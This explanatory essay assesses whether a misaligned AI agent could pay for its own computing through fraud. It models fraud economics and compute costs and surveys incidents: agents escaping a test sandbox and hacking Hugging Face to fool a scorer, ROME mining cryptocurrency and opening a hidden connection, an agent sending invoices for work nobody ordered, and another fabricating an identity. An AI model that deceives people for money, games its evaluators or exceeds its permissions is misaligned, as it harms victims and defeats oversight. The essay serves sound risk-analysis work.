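# Could a misaligned AI fund itself through fraud before defenders adapt?

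## What the question asks and which quantities decide it

Fraud is one way a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system might pay for the computers it runs on. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) connected to software that lets them browse the web, run programs, send messages and use online services over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent that could deceive people into sending it money, and then spend the money on computing, would no longer depend on a human sponsor. How long it could keep this up depends on its income, its costs and how quickly banks, phone companies, email providers and the public shut down its methods.

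METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Misaligned behaviour has involved money at least once. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, caught an agent named ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn digital money) during its training, though nobody had instructed it to. The attempt set off the team's security alarms.

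### Why an AI would need money

Money can be useful to an AI that does not value money itself, because very different goals call for the same means, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. A system trying to pass a test, spread a doctrine or avoid deletion could do any of these better with more computing power, which money can buy. In *On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that a capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to hold on to computing power, money, login credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would get in the way of the objective. His argument does not assume that the system is conscious. It is weaker for short-term goals, since a system that needs only ten more minutes of computing has little use for savings.

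Money is a constraint because large language models are expensive to run. A computer virus costs its author almost nothing after release, since it uses very little of each infected machine's computing power. Anyone can also copy the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that make it up, but running the copy takes specialised chips, which need power and cooling for every word the model produces. Ball calls this running cost the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents could replicate.

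An AI can get around the limit without earning money. It can stay hidden on its developer's machines, where the developer pays for the computing power, or it can hijack someone else's computers. Fraud matters most for an AI that has left its developer and cannot steal enough computing power, or that wants to buy something else, such as human labour.

### Self-sovereign agents and the pull towards crime

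Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a name and a definition to an AI that lives on its own income. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
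- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent could acquire these properties one at a time, and the paper arranges them in four levels. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the program. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and breaks even, meaning that its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost (E[R] ≥ C_op). That cost includes running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A Level 2 agent still depends on one host or account,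 so closing it stops the agent, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent avoids this by copying itself, and its lineage survives as long as new copies start faster than defenders take old ones down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own methods as platforms and markets respond.

A self-funding agent is an AI agent that has no human sponsor and pays for its own computing with money it obtains. It needs only the economic half of this scheme, and it need not be misaligned. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents that pursue fixed objectives set by a developer, and Ball expects some self-sovereign agents to be law-abiding and useful.

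As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Most existing experiments, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, relied on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, which one change of platform policy could end. They accept that self-sufficiency is too hard in the near term, but argue that profit from a narrow trade or an occasional good period may be enough. This argument applies fairly well to fraud, since a scam can make a lot of money for a few weeks before it stops working.

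Ball guesses that competition will push many self-sovereign agents to commit crimes or help others commit them. Agents could take small paid jobs on online marketplaces such as Upwork or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but so many agents could do this work that they would bid the price down to "subsistence", roughly what it costs to keep an agent running. They would then look for better margins, which crime offers "at least sometimes". His examples are hacking, digital theft and exploiting embarrassing secrets buried in large datasets. He does not analyse fraud by persuasion, which is closely related.

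Qu and colleagues describe another route, which does not need a crowded labour market. If an agent deployed for a lawful purpose keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise revenue, it may discover that illicit work pays more and drift towards it. They think good alignment training would make this much less likely but would not rule it out.

Ball's argument rests on the doubtful assumption that crime will keep its profit margins while honest work loses them. Copies of an agent can crowd into fraud as easily as into freelance work. If thousands of agents run the same scam, they compete for the same victims and teach banks and the public to recognise it. Ball calls it "deeply unclear" how large the labour market of self-sovereign agents will become, and allows that operating independently may not be very profitable and such agents may stay scarce. He is also highly uncertain how much crime to expect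 relative to useful work, and thinks much depends on how people respond. He opposes a blanket ban because he thinks it would shut agents out of lawful trade and push them towards crime. He instead proposes persistent identifiers, so that institutions could freeze the assets of criminal agents and let the others do business.

### What agents have done so far

The clearest case of agents acting against outsiders without human direction is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared software-package service into a message board, used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging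 Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production workers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were trying to cheat, not to make money or survive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

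The agents also did not become independent of OpenAI. Ball points out that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing, so he calls them rogue but not sovereign. They did use other people's resources without paying, including exposed logins and a container (a walled-off virtual computer) that a customer was renting on the cloud service Modal. But the models ran on OpenAI's infrastructure throughout, so OpenAI could turn them off. It reported that it had shut down most of the model family by July 23, four days after the alert that exposed the activity. By then, the agents had had internet access for eleven days.

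The incident offers little evidence about fraud. One agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and flagged the idea as possible social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. It was told on the message board not to write without explicit consent. Agents that were already breaking into a company's servers evidently still observed some limits on dealing with real people, at least in that exchange. The incident didn't show whether such agents could persuade strangers to pay them, or whether they could keep the money.

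Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) sorts such events into types. AI systems have broken out of their own environments and into other people's. Sourbut thinks full escape is still hypothetical but may be near.

### Fraud as a stream of payments

Fraud is taking money by deception. In authorised payment fraud, the fraudster tricks the victim into making the payment. In unauthorised fraud, the fraudster spends from a stolen card or account without the victim's agreement. In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays upfront for goods or money that never arrive. An everyday example is the purchase scam, in which the seller doesn't have the goods on offer. Investment fraudsters promise returns on an asset that is worthless or does not exist. Romance fraudsters build a false relationship with the victim and then ask for money. Impersonation fraudsters pose as a bank, a public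 authority or a relative in trouble. Business email compromise targets companies, usually through a message that appears to come from a manager or supplier and directs a payment to an account the fraudster controls.

All of these need a channel, which is a working means of reaching people plus an account that can receive their money. The account is often a mule account, a bank account in another person's name that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. Defenders can disrupt either part. A takedown removes a website, server, phone number or account used in fraud, while a bank can freeze or recall the payment. A decoy victim is a person or AI agent who poses as a victim to waste the fraudster's effort and learn which accounts collect the money. This practice is also called scambaiting.

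Six quantities describe the business:

| Symbol | Quantity | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | contacts: people the fraudster reaches | people per day |
| p | conversion rate: the share of people contacted who end up paying | fraction |
| v | average payment per paying victim | dollars |
| k | kept fraction: the share of victims' payments that the fraudster can finally spend, after freezes, recalls, fees and seizures | fraction |
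| c | cost per contact, averaged over payers and non-payers | dollars |
| T | closure time: how long a channel, or a whole fraud method, works before defenders stop it | days |

An average contact brings in p·v·k and costs c, so daily net income is n(p·v·k − c).

Differences between victims affect both p and c. A viable victim is someone a given scam would get money from, and victim density is the share of such people in the population contacted. Density sets an upper limit on p, because nobody else will pay, however much effort the scammer spends. Someone who takes up the scammer's effort but never pays is an attacker's false positive, and c should include the cost of long conversations with such people.

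Whether a fraud channel makes money depends on both its daily income and how long it stays open, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent contacts 1,000 people a day and one in a thousand pays $200. The agent keeps half of that, an average of 10 cents per contact, and spends 4 cents on each contact, so it nets $60 a day. It also pays $20 a day for computing not used for contacts, which leaves $40 a day to recover the $300 it spent opening the channel. Recovering that takes seven and a half days. If the bank closes the account after five days, the agent has lost $100. If the channel lasts thirty days, the agent has gained $900, enough to cover its $20 daily bill for another 45 days with no income.

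If the conversion rate halves, the average contact brings in 5 cents and nets 1, and net income falls from $60 a day to $10. That does not cover the standing bill, so the agent loses money however long the channel stays open. Halving the kept fraction has the same effect, so a bank's fraud team can cut the agent's income as much by recovering money as a public campaign does by warning people.

The example oversimplifies by treating the quantities as independent. Doubling n would probably shorten T, because more people would report the scam. The example also leaves out the delay before payment. A romance fraud may take weeks to produce its first dollar, and it earns nothing if the channel closes before then.

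Closure time (T) can also mean either the time until the agent loses a single account or phone number, or the time until it loses the whole method. An agent that loses an account or number has to open another, and if it can do that easily, it can keep operating with a T of a few days. If the whole method stops working, because banks now block that kind of payment or because everybody recognises the story, the agent has to find a different fraud.

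### Earning, breaking even and growing

People often run together three questions about all this, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether the AI can earn anything. To do so, it has to find one person who pays and keep the money long enough to spend some of it. A news story about a successful AI-run scam, by itself, helps answer only this question.

To cover its own costs, the AI needs enough income over a stated period to pay for ongoing computing, failed contacts and the replacement of closed channels, and to make up for recalled payments. Whether it can do this depends on the price of computing as well as on how gullible victims are. The choice of period matters because an agent with savings can survive a bad month.

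To grow, the agent needs a surplus after covering its expenses, and it must turn that surplus into new channels or new copies faster than defenders remove the old ones. The authorities have limited time to stop an agent that is growing. One that only breaks even remains about as large a problem as it was at the start, so they can deal with it at the pace they deal with other criminals.

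## How much money the AI would need, and what honest work would bring

An estimate of how much money a self-funding agent would need starts with the rent on AI chips. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient unit because many cloud companies rent it by the hour and publish their prices.

### The price of computing

Most companies charge between $2 and $7 an hour for an H100 without a long commitment, and the market median is about $3.39, according to Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. Amazon's cloud business charges $5.97 an hour per chip for blocks of eight H100s that customers pay for in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Customers who sign up for a year pay less, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

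The number of chips an agent needs depends on the size of its model. A strong open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) might have a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026*, so a machine with eight of them has 640 gigabytes. That is enough for the model and some of the text it is working on. At the median price of $3.39 per chip per hour, one agent with a machine to itself costs 8 × $3.39 × 24 = $651 a day, or about $238,000 a year.

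One machine can handle requests from many agents at once, and agents spend much of their time waiting for web pages, replies and programs. If 20 agents share each machine, a thousand agents need 50 machines, or 400 chips. At $3.39 per chip per hour, that costs 400 × $3.39 × 24 = $32,544 a day, or about $33 per agent.

There is no agreed size for a cluster that could support serious AI research. A thousand chips is a modest assumption. That many could train and compare models of a useful size, but the leading AI companies have far more. At $3.39 per chip per hour, they cost $81,360 a day (1,000 × $3.39 × 24), or nearly $30 million a year.

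| Target | H100 chips | Per day at $2.35 an hour | Per day at $3.39 | Per day at $5.97 | Per year at $3.39 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with its own machine | 8 | $451 | $651 | $1,146 | $238,000 |
| A thousand agents, 20 to a machine | 400 | $22,560 | $32,544 | $57,312 | $11.9 million |
| Research cluster | 1,000 | $56,400 | $81,360 | $143,280 | $29.7 million |

The most uncertain number here is how many agents can share a machine, which depends on how busy they are and how much text each one has to keep in memory. With five to a machine, the thousand agents cost about $130,000 a day, and with a hundred they cost about $6,500. The chip prices in the table differ by a factor of only two and a half, but they can change quickly. SemiAnalysis found that the one-year price had risen almost 40% in the five months to March 2026. It also found that on-demand capacity had sold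 out for every type of chip, so an agent with money might have found nothing to rent.

### Paying by the token

An agent could avoid renting a whole machine by paying a company for each token (a word or part of a word) that its model reads or writes. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives a rough idea of the cost. Its seven agents used about $2,800 of model time in three days, or $133 per agent per day. At that rate, one agent costs about $49,000 a year. A busy agent would cost more, because most of these agents chose to sit idle most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours straight.

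Research agents cost more in one experiment. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. Two runs used $1,130 and $1,235, about $200 a day each, according to R&D World. Another, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The original authors reviewed two of the agents' papers and rejected both, so an AI that could afford a research cluster might still get little research out of it.

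These bills are mostly for leading companies' models, and open-weight models usually cost less per token. But paying by the token means running on somebody else's model. If a misaligned AI's goals come from its own training, they are in its weights, and another company's model may not share them. To keep its goals, the AI may have to rent a machine to run its own weights, which brings the bill back to around $651 a day.

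The AI could cut that bill by running only part of the time. Jarvislabs charges by the second, and at the median price two hours a day on an eight-chip machine would cost $54. Running Unattended, the public log of a small business operated by an AI, describes an agent that runs in a few scheduled sessions a day and keeps its memory in text files between them. But a fraudster offline for 22 hours a day would answer its victims slowly, and some would lose interest.

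### Why a dollar may not buy a dollar of computing

Renting chips usually requires an account in someone's name and a payment method the provider accepts. Tally, the agent behind Running Unattended, had both because a human opened its accounts and gave it a prepaid card. An agent with no human sponsor would have to find someone willing to rent chips for it in their own name, or a seller that asks few questions, and either could charge extra for the risk. The agent might also lose any money it had prepaid if the provider closed the account.

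The kept fraction does not include this loss. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the agent keeps half of what victims pay and that each dollar it spends buys only 70 cents' worth of computing at the normal price. To cover a bill of $651 a day, it has to spend $651 ÷ 0.7 = $930, so it needs $1,860 a day from victims. The agent may therefore have to take a good deal more from victims than the published price of chips suggests.

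### What agents earn when told to make money

Fraud is only worth the trouble if it pays better than honest work. The newest test of what honest work pays is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. The testing company Andon Labs had three of the most capable public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, start five real businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments and 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned human help and unsolicited sales messages, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

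All 15 businesses lost money. Claude's five made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 each. Even Santa Picked Up, which made four sales, lost $177. Gemini's businesses made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent so little, with an average loss of $89. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports total revenue of $698. That is about $14.50 per business per day before costs, roughly a ninth of the daily model bill for one of Bottleneck Labs' mostly idle agents.

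Astra's result shows little about how much it could have earned. Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion that Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元. Three days is also a short time for a new shop to find customers. A longer test might bring in more money, but the agent would also have to pay for more computing.

Earlier tests with weaker models also went badly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave one model $5,000, a computer with internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs, according to Meyers's *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, a summary of METR's May 2026 report. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours and $350 to make it grow. The app gained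 five users and no new revenue. The agent processed 320.7 million input tokens that day, about 25 times the daily average in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent test, so processing more tokens evidently isn't enough to produce sales.

Another group ran a software company with eleven agents and a human who set its direction. After 30 days, the company had spent $4,999 on computing and earned $207, according to *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live*. That is about four cents earned per dollar spent. The agents had built seven products, and the group concluded that the hard part was getting them to customers. Bottleneck Labs' agent likewise made real improvements to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people.

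Agents do better when they already have customers. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops Claude, had an AI run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic told the first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It still lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

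Newer models and better tools had largely eliminated the shop's loss-making weeks by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better.

The shop was still far from supporting itself. People stocked its shelves, approved its purchases and rescued it from bad deals, and its customers worked for the company that had set it up. Its revenue was also small. A second agent, acting as its manager, set a revenue target of $15,000 for a quarter and at one point reported that the shop had reached 18% of it. Meeting the full target would have brought in about $163 a day, before the cost of stock.

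Businesses with rent and wages to pay have done worse. A Stockholm café run by a Google Gemini agent took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 in about its first month, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of that spending was for setup, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. In September 2026, the café and a shop that Andon Labs had opened in San Francisco were both still losing money, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

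Agents did better in two other cases. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes an experiment in which a team of agents raised $2,000, though human visitors could talk to the agents and sometimes steered them. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that Japanese researchers gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, but the sixth was still operating after five months by working as a freelancer. The report is second-hand and doesn't establish what the agent's computing cost, but if it is right, an agent can sometimes support itself through honest work.

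Models do better in simulated businesses than in real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run an imaginary vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of $15,515. That is about $42 a day, well short of what it costs to run an agent continuously. Scores have risen as models have improved, and Project Vend shows that a real business can also improve quickly. The real-world losses of December 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what models will earn a year later.

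They are also an imperfect guide to fraud. An honest seller has to deliver something people want and usually needs time to build a reputation, while a fraudster can take the payment and disappear. But both have to get the attention of strangers, and most of these agents failed at that.

### When agents stop being honest

Some agents turned to dishonest methods when honest ones brought in nothing. Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300, a computer and a bank account each, and told them to make as much money as they could. Over 72 hours, the agents sent 2,797 emails and made no sales. One of them, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 model, emailed strangers free, unsolicited reviews of their public code. When it reached its limit on outgoing email, it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered and that it had not done. Another agent, which ran on Grok 4.5, sent invoices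 totaling $81.

The Qwen agent considered in its written reasoning whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". So it may have been overeager to sell more than deliberately fraudulent, though anyone who paid would still have lost money. Nobody knows how many recipients would have paid, because Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices once complaints came in. One payment of the average invoice, $247, would have covered nearly two days of model time at the test's average rate.

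Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a harsher test. The blog's author, Paras Chopra, told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned them they would die if they ran out of tokens. Each $100 they earned would buy another million tokens, a price about ten times what Bottleneck Labs paid on average. To avoid harming anyone, Chopra had another language model simulate the internet by making up the web pages, emails and other responses the agents received.

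Neither agent earned anything. The one with 10,000 tokens left repeatedly generated reminders to stay within the law and gave up when it had 418 left. The other had a million tokens and was much less scrupulous. When a freelance site required its real identity, it made up a name, date of birth, address, phone number and education. It also claimed work experience it could not support when it applied for a $120 spreadsheet job. Its best prospect was a $10 tip for reading text from images, but none of its five answers were approved before the run reached its 50-turn limit.

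Each budget was tested only once, which is too few runs to tell whether the larger budget made the agent less honest. Both agents also suspected that they were in a simulation, so the one that lied may have thought that nobody would be hurt. Their lack of income is weak evidence about the real job market, because a language model decided which jobs paid.

ROME, an Alibaba-affiliated agent, came closer to getting money by taking computing power to mine cryptocurrency during its training, instead of persuading anyone to pay. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes how the team traced security alerts to the agent. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept coming back, and the team found that their times matched moments in the training records when the agent was running code. ROME had been mining on some of the chips meant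 for its training. It had also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall.

The researchers regard the mining and the connection as side effects of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards an agent for successful actions. They don't show that ROME wanted money for anything, or say how much the mining earned. Mining is unlikely to support an agent that rents its chips, because if an H100 could earn more by mining than it costs to rent, its owner would have good reason to mine with it instead of renting it out. Mining makes more sense for an agent using someone else's chips for free, but that agent already has the computing power it would otherwise need to buy.

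## What fraud earns now: reported losses and measured response rates

Americans alone lose billions of dollars a year to fraud. We can estimate what an AI agent new to fraud could earn by assuming it takes a share of that total, or by measuring how many people respond to a single campaign and scaling up. The two methods give very different answers, and each can mislead.

### What victims report losing

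The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. About $17.7 billion of that came from cyber-enabled fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rest includes crimes such as ransomware and data breaches. Dividing losses by complaints gives an average for each type of fraud:

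| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
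| Non-payment or non-delivery of goods | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Advance fee | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,100 |

A few very large losses pull these averages far above what a typical victim loses. In a separate database kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025. The 6% of victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). That works out at about $310,000 for each of these 6,769 people. Most of the reported losses were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

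This difference affects how many victims an agent would need. Under the previous section's assumptions, an agent with its own eight-chip machine needs $1,860 a day from victims, or about $679,000 a year. Six investment fraud victims with average losses would cover that. If each victim lost $1,000, the agent would need 679 of them, or nearly two a day.

The FBI linked $893 million of the 2025 losses, about 4%, to AI, from 22,364 complaints. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, business email compromise for $30 million, romance fraud for $19 million, and "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, for $5 million. The breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of these complaints and $799 million of the losses.

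The AI label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It could cover a fake investment in an AI company even if people wrote every message, and it leaves out victims who never realised that AI had helped deceive them, of whom the FBI thinks there are many. The figure also does not distinguish scams run by an AI from those in which a criminal used a chatbot to tidy up an email, so it is almost useless for estimating what an agent could earn by itself.

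### How $15.9 billion becomes $200 billion

Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in 3 million reports to the FTC's database, according to the agency's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion and impostor scams for over $3.5 billion. The FBI passes its complaints on to the same database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

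The FTC's figures for individual losses look much smaller than the FBI's. The FTC puts the average loss to an investment scam at "over $10,000" but does not say which kind of average it used. A median, the loss of the victim in the middle, would be far below the FBI's mean of $118,500. According to the FTC, only 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. That increase helped raise total losses by a quarter, though the number of reports hardly changed.

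The FTC's testimony cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. Adjusting for unreported losses, the FTC estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about fifteen times what they reported.

The FTC's estimates of older adults' fraud losses in 2025 run from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on the method. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's warning that under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

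The same complaints can support very different estimates of total losses, depending on how often people report large ones. Of the $3 billion that older adults reported, $2.1 billion came from people who lost at least $100,000 and $0.9 billion from everyone else. As a simplified example, suppose that only one victim in twenty reports a smaller loss, but that everyone reports a large one. The true total is then 20 × $0.9 billion + $2.1 billion, or about $20 billion. If only one in twenty reports a large loss too, the total is 20 × $3 billion, or $60 billion.

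*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, makes a similar adjustment to the FBI's data and estimates that online scams and crimes cost $119 billion or more in 2024. The group's update for 2025 puts the total at $148.2 billion, including $80.7 billion involving cryptocurrency, and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). All three 2025 figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by a general allowance for under-reporting, and every problem with the AI label applies to it too.

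### One exaggerated answer can add $10 billion

Surveys can reach victims who never complain, but one or two answers can produce most of a national loss estimate. The Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explain how this happens in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011).

If researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to fraud and use the answers to estimate a total for 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. A single reported loss of $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate. If the respondent misremembered, exaggerated or typed an extra zero, that error is also multiplied by 200,000. The same claim in a complaint to the FBI would add only $50,000 to the FBI's total.

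In many surveys, errors partly cancel out because some people guess too high and others too low. This works badly for fraud losses because most people lost nothing, so their answers can only be wrong by being too high. A larger sample helps, but it has to be very large because a few people account for so much of the loss. A survey of 1,000 people will come out much too low if it happens to miss everyone who lost $300,000, and much too high if it includes two of them.

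These problems also affect complaint totals that agencies adjust for unreported fraud. An agency cannot tell from its own complaints how many victims did not report, so it has to survey people, and errors in their answers carry over into the multiplier it uses.

### Why a small share of the total is not a forecast

A total like the FBI's $20.9 billion is not evidence that an AI could capture even 1% of it. A 1% share sounds like a cautious assumption, but it would come to $209 million a year, enough to pay for seven of the thousand-chip research clusters priced in the previous section.

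The losses are also closer to an entire industry's revenue than to its profits. Fraudsters pay for advertising, phone lines, couriers, staff and the use of other people's bank accounts, and banks freeze some of the money before anyone can spend it. Some losses, such as a company's costs after a data breach, never reach a fraudster.

The total for reported losses doesn't show how much labour the fraud took. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, with $7.2 billion in reported losses, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. These workers may talk to one victim for weeks. An AI responsible for 1% of all investment complaints would have about 730 victims a year. If one in every thousand people it approached paid, a figure invented for illustration, it would have to approach 730,000 people a year and keep up long conversations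 with many of them. We can't tell from the total whether it could, because the total leaves out the number of people contacted (n), the conversion rate (p) and the cost per contact (c).

A newcomer would compete with existing fraudsters for the same victims. It might take some of their income, but only by being more persuasive, faster or cheaper to run, and the established groups can use AI too. Someone who has just lost their savings to one scam also has little left to lose to another.

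The market for investment fraud might still have room for newcomers. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose by 52% in 2025, from 47,919 to 72,984, so fraudsters seem to have found new victims and not just competed for the old ones. But total losses rose by only 32%, because the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. The average could have fallen because the market is crowded or because people have become more willing to report smaller losses, and we can't tell which from the FBI's figures.

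### Measuring a spam campaign from the inside

A better estimate would start with how many people a fraudster contacts and how many of them pay. Fraudsters rarely publish those numbers, and researchers cannot ethically run a scam to find out. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) instead measured a campaign that criminals were already running.

The campaign belonged to Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's master servers issued orders, some infected computers relayed them, and others, called workers, sent the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight virtual computers they controlled, which the network then used as relays. When an order to send spam passed through, the researchers' software replaced the links in it with links to their own websites.

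The researchers' sites looked like Storm's but were harmless. One imitated an online pharmacy but accepted no personal or payment details. Another imitated a greeting-card site that tricked visitors into installing Storm, but its program only reported that someone had run it. The workers would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway, so the experiment added no spam, and it protected anyone who clicked. The researchers filtered out visits from automated programs, which made most of the requests to the pharmacy site.

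The pharmacy campaign lasted 26 days, and Storm sent messages on 19 of them. This is how many got through each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages Storm tried to send | 347.6 million | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 | about 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | about 1 in 376 |

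Storm sent about 12.4 million messages for each sale. Nobody knows how many reached an inbox, because a mail server can accept a message and then put it in the junk folder. In the researchers' test accounts, the popular webmail services filtered the spam very well. The sales count may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale, and some visitors might have changed their minds before paying.

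People were much more willing to download a free program than to buy something. CCIED's *Spamalytics* project website reports that Storm's greeting-card messages produced one infection for every 265,000 sent, and an April Fools' Day version one for every 178,000. One in ten visitors to the linked sites ran the program. A response rate from a campaign that asks only for a click would therefore greatly overstate how many people would pay.

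### From 28 sales to $3.5 million a year

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Kanich and colleagues used this to estimate the annual revenue of the whole botnet:

1. Spread over the 19 active days, $2,731.88 is about $144 a day.
2. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network. Dividing $144 by 0.015 gives about $9,600 a day for all of Storm, which they rounded to $9,500.
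3. If Storm ran the campaign every day at that rate, it would take in $9,600 × 365, or about $3.5 million a year.

Each step adds uncertainty. Chance could easily have produced 19 sales or 40, which would put annual revenue between $2.4 million and $5 million. If the researchers had seen 3% of the network, the estimate would halve. The estimate also leaves out days when the campaign was idle, and including them lowers revenue to about $7,000 a day, or $2.6 million a year.

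Even so, the measurement was much better than the guesses of the time. Joshua Corman of IBM had claimed that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". The estimated revenue from the pharmacy campaign, which was only part of Storm's activity, was at least 200 times smaller.

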